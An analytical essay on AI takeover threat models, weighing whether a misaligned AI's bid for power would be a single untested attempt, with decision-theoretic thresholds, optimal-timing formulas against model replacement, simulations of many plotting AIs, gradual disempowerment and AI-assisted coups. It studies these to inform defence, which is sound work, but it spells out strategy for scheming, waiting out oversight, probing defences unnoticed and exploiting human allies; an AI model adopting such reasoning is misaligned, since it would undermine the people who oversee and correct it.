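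### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is about a different untested plan, humanity's attempt to build a safe superintelligence. He uses "oneshotness" to mean that a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to try again. He argues from three historical cases that preparation makes such projects less likely to fail but does not make them safe.

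NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio in case it needed repairs. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and the engineers never regained contact. The calculation with ten steps assumed that the planner's means of repair would keep working, but this attempted repair left the engineers unable to make any more.

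The Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, went silent in 1993 after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in weightlessness during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, vacuum test chambers, and an excellent understanding of the physics, but it could not reproduce the whole journey on the ground.

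France began building the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, in 1929. French generals expected a German army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans got through fast enough to defeat France. French soldiers could lose many skirmishes without losing the war, but Yudkowsky argues that France still had only one try at the war itself. He adds that a company can redesign a bad shoe, but its founder usually gets only one try at building the company.

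A commenter who had read military historians objected that the forts worked as intended. France meant them to push the fighting into Belgium and towards a single decisive battle, and they did, but the French army lost that battle. This objection barely affects Yudkowsky's point. But the commenter also mentions that the high command ignored French war games which had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes. The rehearsal had therefore found the fault in France's plan, but France was unwilling to believe the result.

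All three cases are failures, so they can't show how often first attempts fail. Another commenter, a former aerospace engineer, estimated that until about 2009, around half of all cubesats, which are very small satellites that universities often build, never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%, partly because new teams could buy parts that had already flown. Putting a cubesat into orbit is easy by the standards of spaceflight. For landing a probe on the Moon or Mars, the engineer guessed that a clever but naive team would have about a 0.3% chance of success on its first attempt. Even the early cubesats' success rate was more than a hundred times higher than that, so we can infer little about a first attempt's chances unless we also know how hard the task is.

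### How much smaller trials teach

Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that some failures with AI would be final, but they disagree with him about how much people can learn beforehand from weaker systems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* in 2022 that people do have to succeed on the first critical try, but that they could still "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" (quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*). A defender of Yudkowsky answered that Yudkowsky had never denied this. The question is whether people can learn enough, just as a painter worried about the rent needs to know whether they will sell enough paintings, not whether selling paintings brings in money.

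Sam Marks, another safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that each new level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with less capable systems can change this chance substantially. How much it helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, calls this a quantitative disagreement about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and he does not think Yudkowsky's examples can settle it.

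Greenblatt seems right about this. Suppose ten things have to go right for a superintelligence to be safe, and each would go right 70% of the time if nobody had experimented on weaker systems. The chance that all ten go right is then about 3%. If experiments raise each to 90%, the chance rises to 35%, and if they raise each to 97%, it rises to 74%. Someone who believes the 90% figure and someone who believes the 97% figure both think that experiments help enormously, but only the first should expect disaster. We can't learn from the loss of the Mars Observer which figure is right for AI.

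Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, points out that being first is a matter of degree. A rocket sent into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first try, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule to the space station hardly is, even if the astronauts are new. He thinks the AI case is close to the rocket, largely because an AI may be able to tell a test from a real opportunity. Engineers would trust their ground tests much less if a capsule's software ran differently whenever it was on the ground. He would give people about a two-thirds chance of success if there were only one critical try, but he expects several, and at those odds the chance of succeeding at two independent tries is only 44%. After also accounting for poor understanding and competitive pressure, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or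 90%.

Carlsmith agrees that people can learn from failures that are not final, and he asks whether they could avoid some critical tries. If the rest of the world were strong enough compared with each AI system, no single system could take over alone, whatever it wanted. He thinks it would be harder to prevent a group of systems from being able to take over together.

### Whether the AI has the same problem

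One reader of *Irretrievability* asked whether the AI's bid for control would also be a single try. If so, the first bid would probably fail, and people might then get a second chance at building a safe system. That would undercut the claim that they have only one. Yudkowsky can consistently be both pessimistic about human engineering and confident that failure is final only if the AI's untested plan would be much more reliable than a human one.

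A commenter replied that in a war both sides have only one try, and usually one of them wins. Germany's plan in 1940 was as untried as France's, although German troops had practised parts of it, and it worked. An army has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent, whereas a space probe has no opponent whose mistakes could help it. Novelty makes both sides' plans less reliable, so it is not by itself a reason to expect the attacker to lose.

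Another commenter says that a single contest moves the odds towards 50%, which is right if the alternative is a series of similar contests. A side that wins 70% of single contests would win a best-of-five series 84% of the time, so luck helps the weaker side more in a single contest. A one-shot plan would therefore be a poor way for an AI moderately stronger than people to use its advantage, just as the gambler with an edge did better by betting one coin at a time.

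A large enough margin of strength can make up for unreliable steps. The ten-step plan, in which each step works 90% of the time, has a 35% chance of success if every step must work. If the planner is strong enough to win despite any one failure, the chance rises to 74%, and if it can win despite two, to 93%. One commenter compared a superintelligence's first bid for power to playing a single game of chess against a baby, which hardly anyone would want to rehearse. The reader who had asked the question replied that nobody can predict a society as fully as a chess game. Both are good points, but a large enough margin would make up for a good deal of bad prediction. The first AI to make an attempt might not have such a margin, and its opponents would probably have AI systems of their own.

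People and AI systems also differ in what they can learn about each other. People can inspect and rerun a model, which no AI can do to a government. But a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, while governments seldom change their behaviour to mislead an AI that is studying them. An AI would also have difficulty telling real opportunities from those staged by testers. Mythos 5 mistook a real programmer for a simulated one, and a system could also mistake a simulated opportunity for a real one.

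Timing favours the attacker more clearly. Germany chose the month and the place of its attack, while France had to be ready along its whole border for as long as the threat lasted.

How much an attacker gains from having several routes also depends on what it can find out. Suppose there are ten ways to take control, and people have blocked each with 90% reliability, independently of the others. The chance that they have blocked all ten is about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one is open. But an AI that has one try and can't tell which route is open succeeds only 10% of the time. Its chance rises to 65% only if it can find an open route without using up its try, by studying the defences or by testing them in ways that nobody recognises. If it can learn only from trials that people would recognise, having many routes helps it little.

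A failed takeover attempt could still be a disaster for people because, as a commenter pointed out, an AI could do enormous damage even if it didn't survive to rule anything. Low odds of success are therefore only partly reassuring, and much less so if the AI is willing to try despite them.

### Opponents who act at random

Some uncertainty would remain however well the AI knew its opponents, because they could deliberately make themselves unpredictable. The political scientist Alex Weisiger makes this argument in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He says that armies under pressure learn to avoid predictable behaviour, so no single plan is sure to beat them. Even a perfect intelligence would then lose a significant part of the time. He is writing about states that use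 very capable AI against each other, but the argument would also apply to an AI acting for itself.

Weisiger's main example is again the German attack of 1940. If French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner and sent their forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. He thinks a very capable AI might find the best available plan, but that carrying it out would still be a gamble.

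The argument is logically sound. When the watchman chose his warehouse by tossing a coin, even a thief who knew where the silver was found it unguarded only half the time, and greater intelligence would not have helped him. But how well the coin protects the silver depends on how strong the guard is and how much he has to cover. If an attack succeeds with probability g on a guarded place and u on an unguarded one, and the defender guards one of n equally valuable places at random, the attacker can expect to succeed with probability

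[g + (n − 1)u] ÷ n

| Defence | Success against a guarded place | Success against an unguarded place | Attacker's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong guard, two places | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Weak guard, two places | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Strong guard, ten places | 10% | 90% | 82% |

Randomising therefore limits what a clever attacker can achieve, but the limit may be high. In chess, where both players see the whole board, randomising does not help a weak player, and someone who picks moves by rolling dice will lose to almost anyone. Weisiger's claim is strongest where the two sides are fairly evenly matched and must choose without seeing each other's choice. He has in mind wars between advanced armies, and he cites Iraq's defeat in 2003 as a warning of what happens to an army unprepared for modern war.

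A defender also has to be willing to randomise. If the watchman guards the north warehouse 70% of the time, a thief who knows this goes south whenever the silver is there, and has a 70% chance of finding it unguarded. Governments can randomise patrols, inspections and which computer records they examine. They can't randomise who commands the army or whether courts follow the law, because citizens and soldiers need to know these things in advance. Much political behaviour is therefore deliberately predictable, and an AI can plan around it.

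The best poker players win over thousands of hands against opponents who randomise, but they lose many of those hands. Carrying out a one-shot plan is like playing a single hand. This is probably the strongest reason to think an AI's first attempt could fail even if it were a much better strategist than any person, provided its plan had to get past a reasonably strong defence that people had randomised.

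Weisiger adds two limits. The first is that a military AI would probably have blind spots that a determined enemy could find, since current systems are impressive at solving problems but also make unexpected basic errors. Mythos 5's bad arguments about the programmer it attacked give this some support. The second is that new methods lead to countermeasures, as in Ukraine, where both sides have answered drones with jamming equipment and simple netting. Countermeasures would help less against an AI that needed a new method to work only once.

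### How well AI systems predict politics

An untested plan is only as reliable as the predictions behind it, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on how well AI systems predict political events. Most of it comes from tournaments in which AI systems and people estimate the chances of the same events. Researchers usually compare the AI systems with superforecasters, the people with the best records in contests such as Tetlock's Good Judgment Project.

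Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots. It reports that 173 bots entered the spring 2026 round, which had 297 scored questions. The newest results are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), where a score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
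|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. But the bot team included only the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the individual rankings, four professionals finished ahead of every bot.

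A second comparison gives a similar result. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions from prediction markets, many of which require judgement about events with no close precedent. Earlier in 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led the best AI system on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 50 is equivalent to a coin toss and 100 is perfect. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had moved ahead of the superforecasters.

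Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so current AI systems are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the Institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for the gap gets less reliable with time. The Metaculus results don't have this weakness, because both teams answered the same questions in the same season. Together, the two sets of results are strong evidence that the best AI systems now forecast short-term public events about as well as the best people.

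It is less clear that either group has much insight of its own. On the market questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price, which combines many people's opinions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying that price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that no forecaster had clearly beaten the price, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. An AI planning a takeover would have no market price to copy.

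Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would never do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance decides much of what happens and that good human forecasters are already near the limit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who disagrees with them about a lot, quotes this prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) but has found no decisive reply. The results so far fit both their view and the view that AI systems have only just caught up and will keep improving. The next year or two should show which is right. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI could be far better than people at mathematics and still be unable to say with confidence what a cabinet will do next week.

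AI systems already do research much faster than people. One answered a question of Alexander's in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A year earlier, he had written that AI could not compete with the best people on political questions. A planner with that speed could compare thousands of plans and choose one that depended on few uncertain predictions. That might help it more than a small gain in accuracy, since a plan that depends on ten predictions, each 90% reliable, has only a 35% chance of working if they fail independently.

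Most tournament questions are about familiar events, such as elections and wars, and are settled within months. Alexander notes that there is much less evidence about forecasts of long-term or truly strange events. He asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres, and they gave chances of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who hopes for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the range of questions they were good at. An AI's attempt to take over the world would be much further outside that range.

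de Neufville also finds that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning. In a tournament that costs them a few points. Suppose instead that an AI's plan has a 30% chance of working, a trial would raise this to 60%, and the trial carries a 30% risk of ending the project. The AI should hold the trial, which would bring its overall chance to 42%. But if it wrongly believes that the plan already has an 80% chance, it will refuse any trial with a risk above 20%. It will go ahead untested, and seven times out of ten it will fail.

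## When an AI would act, and whether it needs one decisive attempt

Even an AI that judged its chances correctly would have to decide whether they were good enough. A 30% chance of ruling the world might appeal to a system that expects its developer to delete it next week, but not to one that already gets most of what it wants by working for people.

### How good the odds have to be

Let W be the value an AI places on winning, C the value of complying with people, and F the value of trying and failing. An attempt that works with probability p is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average, which is more than C only if

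p > (C − F) ÷ (W − F)

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values compliance at 50, it should act only when its chance of success is above 50%, but if it values compliance at 5, the threshold drops to 5%. If failing would be no worse than complying, perhaps because its developer is about to delete it, it should act on any chance of success.

Carlsmith breaks an AI's choice about whether to attempt a takeover into four parts: how content it is with its best legitimate option, how much it wants what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing. His example is an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. Suppose she values a successful theft at 100, her present life at 20 and getting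 caught at −40. She should steal if her chance of success is above 43%, which it is. If guilt over lying and stealing would lower the value of both success and failure by 20, the threshold would rise to 57%, and she should not steal. A better lock or a higher salary could also deter her. Carlsmith thinks developers should likewise combine limits on what an AI can do with training that shapes what it wants.

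Arguments that an AI would try to take over often skip this weighing. Carlsmith links this to their focus on a superintelligent AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI has little reason to worry about failure and can choose a method it has no objection to, so even a slight preference for ruling the world would be enough for it to act. In the comments on his 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith says he doesn't have a very clean argument that weaker systems would seek power, only a list of difficulties that get more worrying as takeover gets easier. A critic quoted there points out that toddlers and toads would also achieve more of their goals if they had more power, but it doesn't follow that they will try to disempower humanity.

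Matthew Barnett argues in the same discussion that compromise could be better for an AI than takeover, even if takeover were easy. An AI might get very rich by trading and obeying the law, and the gains from conquest might shrink relative to the gains from trade as conquest got easier. If trade would give it 97% of what successful conquest would, and failure would leave it with nothing, it should not attack unless its chance of winning is above 97%. If the fighting would destroy so much that winning was worth less than trading, it should not attack even if it were certain to win. Another commenter expects the best peaceful offer to be worth almost nothing to an AI whose values hardly overlap with ours. Barnett replies to such worries that people with different values already live together without constantly trying to overthrow each other. But no single person could defeat everyone else, so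 this is weak evidence about a system that could.

When an AI would act also depends on how ambitious its goals are. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of systems that behave well in training to gain power later, describes a model that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might make a dozen before its developers noticed and retrained it, or 10⁷⁰ after a takeover, so it would try even with a very small chance of success. A model that wanted only to make at least one paperclip would do better to make it now. titotal describes an AI that attacks with a one-in-a-million chance of success because the prize is a galaxy, but doubts that such fanatical systems are likely.

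### When to stop waiting

An attempt can pass this test today and still be worth postponing. If an AI has a 40% chance of success now and would have a 50% chance next year, it should wait unless the risk of losing its opportunity before then is above 20%. This is the same rule as for rehearsals, with a year of waiting in place of the trial.

To find the best moment, let p(t) be the chance that an attempt would work after t years, and let h be the yearly rate at which developers replace systems like this one. The chance that the AI is still running after t years is e^(−ht), so a plan to wait that long and then act succeeds with probability e^(−ht)p(t). That is highest when

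p′(t) ÷ p(t) = h

where p′(t) is the speed at which the success chance is rising. The AI should wait as long as its success chance is growing faster, in percentage terms, than its chance of survival is shrinking. The rule treats replacement as no better for the AI than a failed attempt.

Suppose p(t) = 1 − e^(−0.5t), which gives 39% after one year, 63% after two and 92% after five. The best time to act is then t = 2 ln(1 + 0.5/h).

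| Replacement rate h (chance of replacement within a year) | Best moment to act | Chance that the attempt works | Replaced first | Acts and fails | Acts and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (5%) | 4.8 years | 91% | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 0.25 (22%) | 2.2 years | 67% | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| 1 (63%) | 0.8 years | 33% | 56% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 (86%) | 0.4 years | 20% | 59% | 33% | 8% |

Developers who replace their models quickly would therefore see more failed attempts and fewer successful ones. The last column overstates this benefit because the table follows only one model. If every successor were equally misaligned and had to start from nothing, one of them would eventually act. That first attempt would have a 67% chance of success at a replacement rate of 0.25 and a 33% chance at a rate of 1.

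These figures also assume that the AI has no better option than attempting a takeover. At a replacement rate of 1, its chance of winning is 33% at best, so it should comply if complying is worth half as much to it as winning.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies a case in which waiting never helps. The AI earns a steady reward, people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, and it values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's. Complying is worth about 50 steps of reward. Taking control is worth 99 steps, minus whatever the AI loses by fighting, so it should fight if it would lose less than about 49 steps of reward. Since nothing in the model changes over time, it should fight immediately or never.

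Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds. If failure left the AI with nothing and the fight had no other downside, the AI would need about a 51% chance of winning, and it might reasonably wait if its chances were improving. Saklakov also proves that if an AI would lose nothing by confronting people, and both sides know this, there is no stable peace, because people would do better to shut it down first. The replacement rate therefore depends partly on how dangerous the AI looks. An AI that people suspect has less time before it is replaced, so it has a reason to act sooner, and that gives people a reason to suspect it.

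### Whether an AI can afford to wait

A waiting AI could lose its opportunity in several ways. Its developer might drop the model for commercial reasons, or train it further and change its goal. titotal adds that another AI with different goals could act first, and that people could discover the plan or ban AI altogether. An AI under this much pressure might attack while it was still worse than people at many tasks. It might also be bad at deciding when to act, so the timing rule describes very capable systems better than the first ones that could pose a threat.

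The usual argument for patience, which *Scheming AIs* calls the classic goal-guarding story, is that a model can protect its goal by scoring well in training. Its developers then have no reason to change it, and it can pursue the goal later, when it has more power. Carlsmith is unsure this would work. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make him better at stacking. The altruist might try to keep his values intact by stacking as well as he can, but Carlsmith suspects the adjustments would still change them and make the altruist love bricks.

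Katja Grace suggested a further problem to Carlsmith. If a model behaves well only to protect its goal, many other goals would produce the same good behaviour, so training would not favour the original one. The model's goal might slowly drift from making paperclips to making staples. If the model foresaw this, it might see no point in behaving well.

Goal drift has the same effect as a higher replacement rate. Suppose developers replace models at a rate of 0.25, and the AI expects drift to reduce the value of later success, by its present standards, at the same rate. The two rates add up to 0.5, so the best time to act moves from 2.2 years to 1.4, and the chance of success falls from 67% to 50%.

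If an AI waits, a different AI may get the benefit. In another of Carlsmith's examples, GPT-6 has no chance of escaping human control but GPT-8 will have one. GPT-6 gains nothing by behaving well unless GPT-8 wants something similar, or the two can somehow agree that GPT-8 will share its power. A model that cares only about the next six months has no reason to wait a year for an opening. A model trained by a second-tier company might expect an AI uprising within a few years but doubt that the stronger systems would leave it much. Carlsmith presents these as conditions that patience depends on, and does not think they refute the story.

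If successive models do have similar goals, each loses little by being replaced, and a line of models could wait for years. This is the most worrying case for people, because the models would act only when they were likely to succeed.

### titotal's thousand plotters

Both rules assume that the AI knows its chances. titotal's simulation covers the case where it has to guess. A thousand AI systems are secretly planning to take over the world, and each needs ten years to build up enough resources for, say, an 80% chance of winning. None of them knows how long it needs, so each makes an estimate. The estimates follow a bell curve with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds fall between eight and twelve years. Each AI attacks when its estimated time has passed.

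The date of the first attack depends only on the lowest of these estimates, even though most of them are reasonable. Over many runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, and it never came close to year ten. With only ten systems, the most common date was about 7.5 years. With three, there is a one-in-eight chance that none attacks before year ten, since each has an even chance of guessing too high.

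In a more realistic version, developers release the systems over five years. Later systems are better at planning and forecasting, so the time they actually need falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from three years to one. titotal ran this simulation 10,000 times. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, from a system that needed another 7.6 years. The best systems arrived too late to stop an early one from revealing the threat.

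titotal did find settings that favoured the AI. When the releases were spread over 50 years, the time needed fell from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation fell from ten years to a tenth of a year, the early systems were still preparing when accurate ones arrived and won. Cutting the initial 100 years to 70 was enough to make the first attack premature again.

A sensible AI planning an attack would wait longer to allow for its own uncertainty. Every system would have to add about six and a half years to its estimate for the first of the thousand attacks to come, on average, in year ten. At a replacement rate of 0.25, only one in five would get through that extra wait without being replaced. titotal also doubts that every AI would be so cautious, and a single exception would be enough for an attack to come early.

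titotal's simulation is good evidence that the most overconfident system attacks first, but it doesn't show whether that premature attack would fail. It specifies when each system would be ready, not how its chance of success grows before then. If the chance rises quickly at first and then levels off, as in the formula above, a system that reaches 80% in ten years already has a 46% chance after 3.8 years. If it rises with the fourth power of time, because most of the plan is useless until the last parts are in place, the chance after 3.8 years is less than 2%.

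### Plotters that make the same mistake

titotal draws each estimate independently, which suits a thousand rival conspirators better than a thousand copies of one model. If one copy thinks that governments will collapse within a week, the others probably think so too. Carlsmith expects copies to be very similar in whether they are aligned. Nobody seems to have measured how similar their forecasting errors would be, but we can work out how much it matters.

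The table shows how the first attack changes when part of each error is common to all thousand systems, while the average stays at ten years and the standard deviation at two.

| Share of the variance that is common to all | Average date of the first attack | Chance that no attack comes before year ten |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in titotal's version | 3.5 years | practically nil |
| 50% | 5.4 years | 0.1% |
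| 90% | 7.9 years | 14% |
| 99% | 9.4 years | 37% |
| All | 10 years | 50% |

(The first average is slightly below titotal's 3.8 because that was the commonest date, and a few runs have much earlier attacks.)

When 90% of the error is shared, the thousand plotters act about as early as four or five independent ones would. Four or five may be roughly the right number of independent plotters if a few companies make all the most capable models. titotal would count different versions of a model separately, which raises the number, but versions that share training data probably share mistakes.

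But copies that have seen different things don't always choose alike, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and a thousand plotters in a thousand offices would have seen different things. The true figure is therefore probably between the extremes. The first attack would still tend to come early, but by fewer years than in titotal's version.

Shared errors also change what an early attack looks like. If all the copies think six years is enough, they may all attack in year six, which would do far more damage than one rash system acting alone. If they all think they need fourteen, people would see no attack for fourteen years.

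An early failure might also be too weak to alarm anyone. titotal raises this objection, reasoning that the system worst at judging its chances will probably also be bad at attacking, so people might conclude that AI is harmless. In titotal's imagined history, people dismiss the first rogue systems as poor-quality malware. But titotal replies that the attacks would keep coming and get stronger until nobody could ignore them. If each failure independently had a 20% chance of causing real alarm, ten failures would have an 89% chance of doing so, while two would have only a 36% chance.

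This reply depends on there being many independent plotters, and so does the expectation that the first attack will come early. If there are only four or five, people can expect fewer failed attacks and a longer wait for the first one.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

In titotal's simulation, each AI makes one attack that either works or doesn't. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, and only two clearly involve such an attack: unilateral advantages, which one AI holds alone, and coordination advantages, which several AIs hold together. In the other two, which he calls correlation advantages, people would lose control because many AI systems each sought power for themselves without needing to cooperate, either within a short period or over a long one.

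Suppose it takes people a month to find and contain a rogue system. They can contain twelve in a year if the systems go rogue one at a time, each after the last is contained, but they may never catch up if all twelve go rogue in the same week, even if none of the systems has any information about the others.

| Kind of advantage | Can people reverse it? | What can people see beforehand? | What can the AI systems learn beforehand? |
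|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | The preparations, but not a successful attempt | Perhaps nothing | How the parts work, but not the whole |
| Coordination | The same, and any partner could give the plan away | Messages between the systems, if people monitor them | The same, but not whether their partners will keep their word |
| Short-term correlation | Each case by itself, but not all of them at once | Earlier, isolated cases | What happened in those cases |
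| Long-term correlation | Each case, until too many go uncorrected | Most cases, if someone is looking | A great deal, since some attempts fail and others succeed |

Carlsmith's hope of avoiding a unilateral takeover depends on other powerful AI systems to keep each one in check, but those systems could also rebel together. Keeping them from communicating would help prevent coordination, but they could still respond independently to the same opportunity. A war, a natural disaster or the first rebellion could give many of them an opening at about the same time. titotal expects one attack to trigger others because the remaining plotters would expect a crackdown. That expectation lowers the value of complying, and so lowers the threshold odds of success at which an AI would act.

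The long-term kind gives people more time to notice and correct each case. It also suits learning by trial and error best. A system that failed might never get another chance, but a different one could read about the failure and do better later. No single attempt would decide the outcome, so the argument that an AI gets only one untested try is weak here.

### Losing control without an attempt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and labour has received about 60% of its output for over a century. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI systems did that work instead, wages would shrink, and so would people's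 influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to voters.

All of this could happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Companies that profit from the change can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. People might still get richer as their share of the decisions shrank, because the economy could keep growing. In the worst case, they would eventually be unable to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

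Most steps on this path are reversible when people take them. A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI can rehire them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will do, so twenty years later the bank may find nobody to hire. The steps are also public, though they look like ordinary business decisions. Everyone involved can learn from them, because when one company loses money by giving an AI too much freedom, the next company is more careful. Companies would do the trial and error in the course of business, and no AI would need any skill at overthrowing governments.

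It is debatable whether this counts as a takeover. If people handed over each decision willingly and no AI wanted control, the result might be that nobody was in charge. It becomes a takeover if misaligned systems end up making the decisions and people can't take back the power to make them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. All the feedback in them makes things worse, whereas in the past people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. He adds that beliefs about a technology can change events before the technology does, as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. If enough people expected AI to take control, conflict over that expectation could redirect or reverse the trend.

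He is probably right that people would resist, but that doesn't show that they would win. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. Strikes and boycotts work because employers need workers and customers, so resistance could most easily reverse the gradual route early on, when there was least to be alarmed about and few people would want to reverse it.

### Power through human allies

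An AI could also gain power by helping a person seize it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might use advanced AI to take over a country. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. A small force might be enough if everyone else stands aside. In 1967, 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana that returned Jerry Rawlings to power.

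Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about the human plotters. But they point out that the plotters might unknowingly be using misaligned systems, which might take power for themselves after the coup.

Permitted work leaves a gap for a misaligned AI because nobody commissions the last step of a takeover. Helping a leader stage a coup would largely close that gap, since the leader commissions nearly all of that step. He supplies the money and the legal authority, and if the coup fails, people will probably blame him first. The AI also sees how an army and a capital city behave when someone seizes power. It then has to displace one person, who has already got rid of his other supporters. Suppose the coup has a 50% chance of working and the AI then has a 90% chance of displacing the leader. Its overall chance is 45%, which could be far better than its chance of defeating a government by itself.

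The leader's method determines how much of this people could see and reverse. A president who weakens courts and election authorities one at a time does it largely in public. Davidson and colleagues count Venezuela, Hungary and Poland among the countries where this has happened, and Poland's governing party lost power in the 2023 election. Building a private army today is slow and takes so many people that someone would notice. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to make building one much faster and easier to hide. A sudden military coup gives little warning, and if machines have replaced the soldiers, a general strike might not undo it.

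One weakness of this route for the AI is that a leader has good reason to check the loyalty of the systems he depends on, and is less likely to use one that is obviously misaligned. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup. They propose this mainly to stop human plotters, but it would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to find a useful ally.

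People might also get a warning from smaller plots. titotal points out that far more people want to run a small country or steal a fortune than want to rule the world, and that both are easier. AI-assisted plots of that size should therefore come first, and a king who saw the kingdom next door fall to one would certainly take notice. titotal concedes that the king might respond by getting his own AI.
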